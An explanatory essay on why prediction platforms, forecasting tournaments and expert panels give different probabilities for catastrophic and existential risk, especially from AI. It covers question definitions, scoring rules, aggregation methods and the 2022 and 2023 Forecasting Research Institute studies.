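# Why prediction platforms and expert panels disagree about catastrophic and existential risk

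## The forums and what their probabilities mean

Several organisations publish probabilities that a disaster will kill a large part of humanity before some date, most often 2030, 2050 or 2100. The disasters are mainly nuclear war, pandemics (natural or engineered) and catastrophes involving artificial intelligence (AI). The probabilities come from betting markets, tournaments, surveys of specialists, websites where anyone can enter a forecast, and, since September 2026, language models. These forums often disagree, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

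Two forums can disagree about the risk of catastrophe and still roughly agree about the risk of extinction. In 2022 a group of superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range geopolitical questions) put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 9% and the chance of human extinction by then at 1%. The figures appear in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), a podcast interview. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, publishes a far higher figure for catastrophe but about the same figure for extinction. Greater pessimism among Metaculus users would not explain this by itself, because it should raise both figures. At least part of the explanation must lie in how each forum words its questions, whom it asks, what those people stand to gain, or how it combines their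 answers into one number.

### How each forum arrives at one number

Metaculus asks people for probabilities directly. Anyone can sign up and forecast, according to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, and users can revise their numbers until a question closes. The site then publishes a "Community Prediction", which is a median (the middle forecast when all are ranked by size) that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus hides this figure for a while after a question opens so that early forecasts don't influence later ones. The site also used to compute a "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to users with good records and then "extremised" the result, meaning it pushed the figure further from 50%. Metaculus explained that this was to compensate for systematic biases. It stopped maintaining the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, but older comparisons still quote it, so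 two Metaculus numbers for one question may be two aggregates of the same forecasts. Users mostly compete for scores and a public track record, and only the site's tournaments offer cash prizes.

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if an event happens. A contract trading at 7 cents implies a probability of roughly 7%, and a trader who thinks the true chance is higher can buy and expect a profit. The published probability comes from the price rather than from stated estimates, so people with more money, or more willingness to risk it, move it further. Millions of Americans use the two best-known markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* describes a large and growing amount of AI trading on both. Some other markets use play money, so their reward is closer to that of Metaculus.

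In a tournament, a chosen group of people makes forecasts for a fixed period, usually with prizes. The 2022 superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers planned to have superforecasters and domain experts (people recruited for their knowledge of a particular risk) argue together in teams for money, and expected their forecasts to converge. They did not, so the institute reports a median for each group.

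The same institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. When a forecast changes between rounds, a change in who answered is a less likely explanation than it would be on an open website. A one-off survey may reach more specialists, but each answers only once, and typically nobody scores the answers afterwards.

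Some studies fall between the two. A 2026 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used the Delphi method, in which experts rate risks anonymously, read their peers' reasoning, and then revise their ratings. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 272 experts took part over three rounds in late 2025.

The newest kind of forum has no human forecasters. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by language models. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with no more than one model per family. Each week, every model does its own web research and submits its probabilities with a short rationale, according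 to the institute's project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The headline forecast is the unweighted median of the four, which is the average of the middle two.

AI models have no incentive to be accurate, so the case for relying on their forecasts rests on their record on ordinary short-range questions, where the best AI forecasters now match top humans. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, how quickly that success fades on less ordinary questions is an open problem.

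### Four outcomes with similar names

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a global catastrophe, for LEAP, as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, counting only people alive at the start of that period. Today that would be over 800 million people. Astral Codex Ten points out that it is unclear whether any event in recorded history would meet this threshold.

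Metaculus defines near-extinction as a catastrophe that cuts the human population by at least 95% within 25 years. Extinction means no humans are left, though the XPT also counted a population below 5,000 as extinction.

For deadlines this century these three outcomes sit inside one another. A population that shrinks by 95% over 25 years must lose at least 45% in some five-year stretch, so every near-extinction includes a global catastrophe. And any path from eight billion people to fewer than 5,000 by 2100 must include 25 years in which at least 95% disappear. A consistent forecaster therefore has to obey

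P(extinction) ≤ P(near-extinction) ≤ P(global catastrophe).

The superforecasters' medians of 9% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction suggest that they gave humanity roughly a one-in-nine chance of dying out if a catastrophe happened, though the ratio of two medians need not be the median of everyone's ratios. The ratio between Metaculus's two probabilities is much larger, which implies a much smaller chance of extinction after a catastrophe. Its users may believe that humanity would survive nearly any catastrophe, or different users with different habits may have answered the two questions.

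Existential catastrophe and global catastrophe overlap, but neither category contains the other. Existential catastrophe covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but never regain control over their own affairs, so it could happen without a single death. A war that killed half of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but it would not be an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. Logic alone therefore doesn't determine which of the two should have the higher probability, and figures for them aren't interchangeable.

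The probability of a "catastrophe" depends heavily on how the word is defined. The MIT study defined it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. By that standard, experts judged 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. LEAP's experts gave an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 a probability of 0.3%. The two groups may hardly disagree, because LEAP's definition requires about 800 times as many deaths (10% of humanity) and doesn't count financial losses. LEAP's own forecasts also vary widely with the threshold. Its median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050 to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, but a 2% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe under the 10% definition.

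### Scoring a forecast, and why 2100 defeats it

A forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 9% is stating how strongly they believe it will happen, since nobody can rerun the century a hundred times and count. The AI as Normal Technology newsletter post *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects that no validated model or method supports such beliefs about existential risk from AI, and that precise figures hide this. In most other areas, forecasters can answer such complaints by pointing to their scores.

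A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The obvious rule, which scores you by the probability you gave to whatever happened, rewards exaggeration, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows with a fair die. Your honest probability of rolling a six is about 17%, which would score 0.72 on average. Claiming 5% would score 0.80, because most rolls aren't sixes.

A *proper* scoring rule removes that temptation, so that your best strategy is to report what you believe. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome,

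Brier score = (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who believes the true chance is q but reports p expects a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She can't change the second part, and the first part is smallest when p = q, so honesty wins. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus reports 0.108 for its Community Prediction on the questions that resolved in 2021.

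The logarithmic rule, which underlies all of Metaculus's current scores, is

log score = ln(probability given to what happened),

and here higher is better. In the die example the honest 17% earns −0.45 on average and the exaggerated 5% earns −0.54.

Both rules are proper, but they treat rare disasters very differently. Suppose one person gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9, a heavy extra penalty for the second forecaster. A forecast of zero would score minus infinity. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, so a user who thinks extinction has a one-in-100,000 chance cannot enter that forecast.

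None of these mechanisms works well for a question that resolves in 2100, for several reasons. The usual remedy for a vague forecast is to tie it to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is that all humans will die.

The most obvious problem with scoring these forecasts is delay. A score that arrives in 74 years is too late to help today's forecasters improve or today's readers decide whom to trust. The delay is also uneven. A question about whether something will happen before 2100 can resolve Yes on any day but can resolve No only when 2100 arrives, so until then events can vindicate the alarmed forecasters but can't fully vindicate the sceptics.

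Even a formally proper scoring rule gives a selfish forecaster no incentive to report their true probability of human extinction. If humanity dies out, nobody receives a bad score, so the forecaster cares only about the outcomes in which people survive. In those outcomes, the lowest probability the site allows gets the best score, whatever the forecaster believes.

Even a quick resolution would be weak evidence of which forecast was better. If extinction doesn't happen, the log scores for forecasts of 1% and 0.1% differ by only 0.009. About 250 independent questions of the same kind would all have to resolve No before the record favoured the forecaster who said 0.1% by ten to one. Karger, the institute's research director, concedes in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the XPT's numbers could be too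 high or too low.

Two partial remedies replace the question that matters with one that can be scored. The XPT rewarded people on its long-run questions for predicting what other forecasters would say, a method known as reciprocal scoring. Harford puts some hope in smaller disasters, which happen often enough to observe and might help us understand larger ones.

### One set of forecasts, three headlines

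Suppose five people forecast the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 as 0.01%, 0.1%, 3%, 10% and 30%. A spread this wide is common. The median, or middle forecast, is 3%, and the mean, the sum divided by five, is 8.6%.

Forecasting researchers often use a third method, the geometric mean of odds. They convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so 30% becomes 0.43 and 0.1% becomes about 0.001. Multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root gives 0.0108, which converts back to a probability of 1.1%.

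So a forum could truthfully publish 1.1%, 3% or 8.6%, an eightfold range, without anyone changing their mind. The methods also react to different people:

| Forecasts | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 0.1%, 3%, 10%, 30% | 3% | 8.6% | 1.1% |
| The highest forecast rises from 30% to 90% | 3% | 20.6% | 1.9% |
| The lowest forecast falls from 0.01% to 0.0001% | 3% | 8.6% | 0.43% |

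The mean depends mostly on the most worried person, whose 30% supplies about 70% of the total in the first row. The geometric mean of odds gives a lot of influence to whoever is most confident that nothing will happen. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying forecasts are, which limits the influence of cranks but also that of a well-informed minority. If 45 people out of 100 said 30% and the other 55 said 0.1%, the median would be 0.1%.

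No way of combining the five forecasts is neutral. If you think that one of them is right and have no idea which, the mean is the correct answer. The advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that if news doubles everybody's odds, the combined odds double too, so it doesn't matter whether the group updates before or after pooling its views. Metaculus, the XPT, LEAP and AIRO all report medians, so their figures are easier to compare with one another than with a market price or a survey that reports a mean.

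### Six things to match before comparing two forecasts

1. The outcome, including its threshold and any condition attached to it. LEAP's experts put an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and at 1% if it is rapid, and neither figure is their overall forecast. It also matters whether people are predicting the world or predicting each other's judgments. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* caught an error of this sort in how the institute had presented one question, and the institute corrected it.

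2. The cause. A forecast for catastrophe from any source should be higher than one for AI alone, but the border is blurry. Some LEAP respondents argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated war and disease as substantial risks of their own.

3. The end date. It's tempting to convert one deadline into another by assuming the same risk every year, and this can go badly wrong. AIRO's 0.47% for an AI-caused catastrophe by the end of 2030 would stretch to under 3% by 2050 at a constant yearly rate. Its actual figure for 2050 is 6%.

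4. The date on which people answered. The XPT's forecasters made their last updates in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

5. The people who answered. On extinction by 2100 the XPT's domain experts gave a median of 6% against the superforecasters' 1%, in the same tournament and on the same question.

6. The method of aggregation, including any weighting by recency or track record.

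Few pairs of forecasts pass on all six, but a pair that nearly passes can still be useful if it is clear how the two differ. AIRO's median forecast for a global catastrophe from any cause by 2050 is 8.5%, while the median among LEAP's experts is 4.2%. The threshold, cause and end date are nearly identical. The remaining differences are that the answers were collected a few months apart, the wording varied slightly, and four language models produced AIRO's figure while a panel of human experts produced LEAP's.

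## The 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters

The XPT comes close to a controlled comparison. Its experts and superforecasters answered the same questions, with the same definitions and deadlines, in the same months, and the organisers took a median for each group, so of the six things to match before comparing two forecasts, only the people differed. After four months in which participants could earn money by persuading each other, the two groups' median forecasts of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 still differed by a factor of about eight.

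The idea came from Karger and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose earlier tournaments identified the superforecasters. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that they applied for funding in the summer of 2021, when many people were quoting the risk estimates in *The Precipice*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Those estimates were Ord's alone, and Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic survey to compare them with. Earlier writers had also used "AI risk" to mean anything from mild annoyance to extinction, so the organisers spent about six months on definitions before asking for estimates.

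### How the tournament worked

Karger (2023) counts 169 forecasters in *Forecasting existential risks*, the tournament's full report. Two summary posts written with the institute give different numbers for each group. Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Williams gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams is correct, because the full report lists 32 experts on AI, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk, 9 on climate and 15 generalists, which adds up to 80. Hadshar's own table also shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, more than the 80 Hadshar says took part.

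About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged which of them were experts. They chose more people from AI than from other fields because more of the questions were about AI. Karger calls the result a convenience sample, meaning it consists of whoever was willing to take part and doesn't represent experts in general.

From June to October 2022 the forecasters went through four stages:

1. Everyone forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's numbers.
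2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all the fields. They discussed their forecasts and revised them.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts now argued with each other, and asked for another revision.
4. Each team looked at what other teams had forecast and had a last chance to update.

The tournament had 59 questions. Every participant had to answer the ones about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. Participants also explained their reasoning at every stage, writing roughly five million words in total. Most spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic study that uses the results.

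For short-range questions, the organisers set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. For questions with deadlines after 2030, they used reciprocal scoring. Teammates also voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash.

### The final medians

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Difference (percentage points) |
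|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 | 11 |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 | 5 |
| Global catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 | 2.6 |

In this table, "experts" refers to specialists from every field in the first two rows, but only to about 30 AI specialists in the two AI rows.

The gap on AI extinction is the widest of the four by ratio but the narrowest in percentage points. Karger thinks the right measure depends on how you use the forecasts. If you're multiplying a probability by the damage a disaster would do, an eightfold gap means an eightfold difference in expected damage. If you want to bring a risk below some ceiling, such as 5%, the percentages themselves matter more. Clancy's conclusions about whether faster scientific progress is worth its dangers also depend heavily on which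 group's forecasts he uses.

Most of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts on AI extinction risk already appears in their forecasts of AI catastrophe. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests that superforecasters gave an AI catastrophe about an 18% chance of ending in extinction, and that AI experts gave it 25%. That difference is modest, even allowing for the roughness of the calculation. During the debates, sceptics argued that an AI would struggle to kill the millions of people in remote places and would have little reason to try. If this had been the main source of disagreement, the two groups should have been much closer on catastrophe than on extinction.

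The ratios are far larger for earlier deadlines. The experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2050 was 37 times the superforecasters' (1.1% against 0.03%), and for 2030 it was 200 times (0.02% against 0.0001%). The 2030 ratio is weak evidence, since hardly anybody has practice in telling a one-in-5,000 risk from a one-in-a-million risk. Still, the pattern fits a disagreement that is partly about how soon the danger arrives.

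Experts were also more pessimistic than superforecasters about nuclear war. Nuclear experts gave nuclear extinction by 2100 a probability of about 0.5%, against 0.074% among superforecasters, a ratio almost as large as the one for AI. But both groups gave about 0.004% for extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid impact, so the experts did not give high answers to every question about extinction. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, noticed a similar pattern elsewhere in the results. The groups made similar forecasts where they could use a clear historical record, as with global warming or how often the World Health Organization declares an emergency, but differed on events that have never happened.

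### Paying people to predict each other

With reciprocal scoring, the organisers can check immediately whether participants can predict other people's forecasts. Before the tournament, *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) argued that such "intersubjective" measures should supplement ordinary accuracy scores where feedback is slow.

For each long-range question, participants gave their own belief and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer. Suppose Ana believes that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and Ben believes 0.1%. Ana predicts that superforecasters will say 2% and experts 5%. Ben predicts 0.5% and 2%. The superforecasters' median turns out to be 0.38% and the experts' 3%. Ana's predictions are off by 1.62 and 2 percentage points, and Ben's by 0.12 and 1. If we use a simple rule for illustration and add up the errors,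 Ana's total is 3.62 and Ben's is 1.12, so Ben gets the better score. Their own beliefs, 10% and 0.1%, don't affect the scores.

Asking people to predict another group's answer is meant to encourage them to think harder about extinction. If they expect the other group to be careful and well informed, a good way to guess its answer is to work out the right answer themselves. This depends on who is in the group. In Karger's example, someone predicting how a stranger in New York would answer a complicated question might just say 50%, because they would expect the stranger to say that. The XPT therefore asked participants to predict the answers of superforecasters and experts.

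An experiment by Karger and his colleagues gives some support for paying forecasters to predict what superforecasters will say. They divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups to forecast short-range questions. One group gave its opinions unpaid, another earned money for accuracy, and the third earned money for predicting the superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid one. But superforecasters have a good record on short-range questions, and nobody has shown that they have one on extinction, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works there.

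According to Karger, the published medians are mostly participants' own beliefs, which earned them nothing directly. Hadshar describes the long-run forecasts as incentivised, which is true in the sense that participants could earn money on those questions. Because the beliefs themselves were not directly rewarded, the headline figures depend on participants' honesty and effort in much the same way as a survey's do. The lack of a direct reward also weakens one common objection to the results, that forecasters say "we'll survive" because nobody can collect a prize after an extinction. Alexander largely dismissed this objection because most of the money was for other things.

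People who were better at predicting other people's forecasts, as measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates of risk. Among the 16 superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters overall. Among the top five AI experts, it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts overall. If people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also better at predicting events, these results favour the low estimates. Hadshar reports some evidence that they are, on short-range questions.

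The institute itself advises caution. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community, and many have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may just know how the others think. Five experts are also too few to support much of a conclusion.

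In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) add that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. This error doesn't necessarily mean they were wrong about AI, because someone who is right about a neglected danger could easily assume that others have noticed it too, and would then get a poor reciprocal score.

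### Four months of argument

In the first, private forecasts, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. By the end of the tournament, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap had roughly halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, and the experts' median had gone from twelve times the superforecasters' to about eight times.

Even this overstates how far the groups persuaded each other. Both medians fell, so the superforecasters moved slightly further from the experts' original view. The experts may have listened to the superforecasters or reacted to news during those months. Karger mentions growing attention to AI safety as one possibility. He doesn't put much weight on the change. It passes a conventional test of statistical significance only if you treat each person's forecast as independent, and forecasts from people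 who have spent weeks arguing in teams aren't independent.

The exchanges were of mixed quality. Karger, who followed them as they happened, remembers an expert who based a forecast on Ord's book and a superforecaster who replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. That kind of argument was unproductive. In other exchanges, one participant pointed out a fact that another had overlooked, and the second changed their forecast.

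Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes at length. He thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly, because they asked people to concentrate on at least 15 questions each and encouraged them to look at more. Many superforecasters he met suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, like earlier waves that had ended in disappointment, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who believed AI could never understand causality. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect, and the objection started to look solvable. He suspected the person had other, underlying objections that they never got to discuss.

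Karger and colleagues suggest a psychological explanation for why the disagreement persisted. Ideal reasoners who share their evidence for four months should move towards each other, but ordinary people may look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially on questions where they will never be proved wrong. They note in support that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. I find this only suggestive, since someone who honestly expects the danger to come late would make the same forecasts. The explanation also applies equally well to the superforecasters, who hardly changed their forecasts either.

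Despite their different forecasts, the two groups agreed on some practical priorities. The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks, and how they would assign 100 additional researchers. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. When asked in the survey after the tournament how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on these risks, superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second. Hadshar suggests they thought AI was underfunded at the margin, even if it deserved less total funding than nuclear risk.

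### Did the sample or the procedure create the gap?

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in it regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. Critics suspect that the tournament mainly compared people inside the movement with people outside it.

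A minority of 42% can shift a median a long way. In the extreme case where every attender gave a higher risk than the median expert, the median would be higher than the estimates of about 86% of the non-attenders (50 divided by 58). The typical expert outside the movement could therefore have been much closer to the superforecasters than the published median was. However, the 42% covers experts in all fields, and the share among AI experts might be higher or lower.

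Karger accepts much of this criticism. He says recruitment was somewhat ad hoc and that he would prefer to sample from a defined population. His main reply is that the experts' estimates were similar to those in earlier studies of expert opinion, which is reassuring only if those studies didn't attract the same kind of people. He also says selection could work the other way, because the most alarmed experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were just wrong. If many others stayed away for that reason, the superforecasters' median is too high and the true gap between the two groups is wider.

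We can't tell from attendance at a meetup which came first, because some people probably worry about AI because of the company they keep, while others sought that company because they were already worried. The experts were also more likely to have spent substantial time on the subject. In the previous year, 44% of them had worked more than 200 hours on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters. This difference could reflect expertise or the selection of people who were already worried, and the tournament can't separate the two.

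Dropout is a weaker explanation. About 51% of experts left before the end, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and one theory is that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, such as AI killing everyone. But the gap between the groups' forecasts of AI extinction was already twelvefold in the first private round, before the months of argument. Assuming those early medians include the people who later left, dropout can't have created the gap. Karger considers dropout a big problem for measuring persuasion, because the final round may be missing people who would have changed their minds, though he guesses that those who left wouldn't have moved much.

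Participants also saw a list of earlier estimates of AI risk, many of them around 5%, which could have anchored their own answers near that number. Both groups saw the list, so anchoring would produce a gap only if the experts were more susceptible to it. An institute employee, speaking personally, expected experts to be fairly resistant because most had thought about these risks before. A more serious worry is that the question format distorted both medians. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk that were several orders of magnitude lower when the institute asked for odds and showed examples of rare events beside the question. As of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute hadn't tried this with experts or superforecasters. A similar effect in those groups could mean that every figure in the table is too high, and it could also change the ratios if one group is more comfortable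 with small probabilities.

The remaining complaint is that people didn't engage properly. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, but he saw only a small part of the tournament. According to the full report, well-published researchers from leading AI labs took part. Other participants remembered that the superforecasters and experts met only after months of work, when enthusiasm was fading, and that comment threads were a poor place to work through a complicated disagreement. Alexander doubted that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was enough for someone new to the arguments about AI.

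Karger replies that any study could be criticized for giving participants too little time, because more hours might always have produced agreement. He believes XPT participants were more engaged than those in any earlier study of these risks. The institute's follow-up debate in 2023 covered only AI, and at greater length, but it also ended with very little convergence. Lack of time probably explains some of the XPT's failure to reach agreement, but there is little sign that more time would have closed the gap.

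The two groups may also have differed in how fragile they thought the world was in general. People who gave a high risk for one kind of disaster tended to give high risks for the others, even though an engineered pandemic and a nuclear war have fairly separate causes. Karger says that the data can't distinguish a habit of pessimism from a reasonable belief that the risks are connected, for example because advanced AI would make biological weapons easier to build. The short-range questions haven't settled the matter either, since accuracy on the first 38 to resolve had no clear connection with beliefs about long-run risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

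### How much AI timelines explain

The superforecasters expected powerful AI to arrive later than the experts did, which would lead them to see less danger before 2100, but the difference was not large. The experts' date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The groups' forecasts for three AI benchmarks in 2030 also differed little or not at all.

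A survey after the tournament tested the effect of timing more directly. It asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070, and then to give the probability of human extinction by 2100. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transform the world to a comparable degree. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures are lower than the ones in the table because they include only people who answered the survey. The full report's text compares the 1% with the 0.38% for all superforecasters, which makes the increase look smaller than it was.)

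Even assuming AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters' median would be only half of what the experts gave without that assumption.

A rough calculation shows how much timing contributes. If nearly all the risk of AI extinction by 2100 comes from worlds in which AGI exists by 2070, then

P(extinction) ≈ P(AGI by 2070) × P(extinction, given AGI by 2070).

Dividing each group's overall risk estimate by its estimate conditional on AGI by 2070 gives an implied chance of AGI by that date of 22.5% for superforecasters (0.225% / 1%) and 33% for experts (2% / 6%). The experts' implied chance is 1.5 times as high and their conditional risk is 6 times as high, which together account for the ninefold gap between the survey respondents' overall estimates. On a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios count as equal distances, timelines explain a little under a fifth of that gap. In percentage points they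 explain none of it, because assuming AGI widens the gap from about 1.8 points to 5.

These numbers may be unreliable, since only 21 to 23 experts contributed to them and the product of medians need not equal the median of the products. The implied 22.5% chance of AGI by 2070 is also hard to reconcile with the superforecasters' date of 2060 for advanced AI. The survey's definition of AGI may have been more demanding, or people may have answered the two questions without checking one against the other. Still, timelines would have to matter much more than this to explain most of the gap.

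The remaining disagreement is about what happens once AGI exists. In the debates, the more worried forecasters thought AI systems might not share human values and that people would keep deploying them anyway because they were so useful. The less worried forecasters expected regulation and ordinary caution to prevent the riskiest uses, and were more hopeful about solving the technical problem.

The groups also disagreed widely about how much AI would change the economy. Experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. When forecasters were asked to assume such growth by 2070, instead of AGI, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. The ratio between the groups had fallen from nine to three, which closes about half the gap on a logarithmic scale.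 McCluskey similarly guessed that roughly half of the disagreement about AI's impact this century came from different expectations of how powerful AI would become. So few experts answered that the match could be a coincidence.

Alexander's interpretation is similar. He thought that most participants accepted AGI by 2100 but that superforecasters might see only a 50% chance of it leading to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. This could explain why they gave a lower estimate of catastrophe even if they were no more optimistic about controlling AI. He was guessing, partly from Metaculus forecasts, because the tournament never asked about superintelligence. The results lowered his own estimate of the risk of AI extinction only from 33% to 20–25%, a small change he jokingly justified by pointing out that the participants hadn't changed their minds either.

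The survey also asked about extinction by 2200, again assuming AGI by 2070. The experts' median rose from 6% for extinction by 2100 to 7% for extinction by 2200, while the superforecasters' median tripled from 1% to 3%. The gap between the groups therefore narrowed from sixfold to a little more than twofold.

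## Which forecasters are asked: the 2023 debate study and the Samotsvety group

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, this time only on AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Half the participants were "sceptics" and half "concerned". After eight weeks the median sceptic gave AI a 0.12% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 20%, about 170 times as much.

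That ratio is weak evidence of how far experts and superforecasters disagree in general, because the institute chose participants who disagreed. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the XPT who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. For the concerned group, the institute looked for people it expected to give a probability above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, suggested the first names, and the institute then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. At the end of the study, the highest forecast among the sceptics (2%) was still below the lowest in the concerned group (2.4%).

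The labels also don't correspond neatly to forecasting skill, since several of the concerned participants had strong public records on short-range questions. The study is much more useful for learning why the disagreement persists after debate than for measuring its size.

The 2023 debate study defines existential catastrophe unusually narrowly. Humanity must either die out or collapse to the point where, for at least a million years, the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. This definition excludes a future in which AI rules over billions of healthy people.

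### Eight weeks of supervised argument

The institute designed the study partly to test the complaint that XPT participants hadn't engaged properly. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on the stakes of advanced AI, and most also questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's positions. Moderators attended most of the calls.

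The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and three of the six said they lowered their forecasts because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected. The sceptics' arguments may therefore explain only part of the fall.

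Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and their lists for the opposing side mostly matched the ones their opponents wrote. But people can summarise an argument without fully understanding it, and some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

### Looking for a question that would settle it

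The participants' main job was to find "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the staff came up with about 250 ideas, and the staff turned 33 of these into forecasting questions. Participants spent up to ten minutes on each, and four questions got a fuller treatment of about an hour.

Call the possible crux C and the catastrophe U. Participants estimated P(C), the chance that the crux would happen, and P(U | C), the chance of catastrophe if it did. Their original forecast P(U) then fixes the remaining number:

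P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / [1 − P(C)].

The institute scored each question by its value of information, or how far the answer would move a person's forecast on average:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U)),

where D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). D measures how far a new probability p has moved from an old one q. Compared with simple subtraction, it gives more weight to changes near zero, where most of the sceptics' forecasts were.

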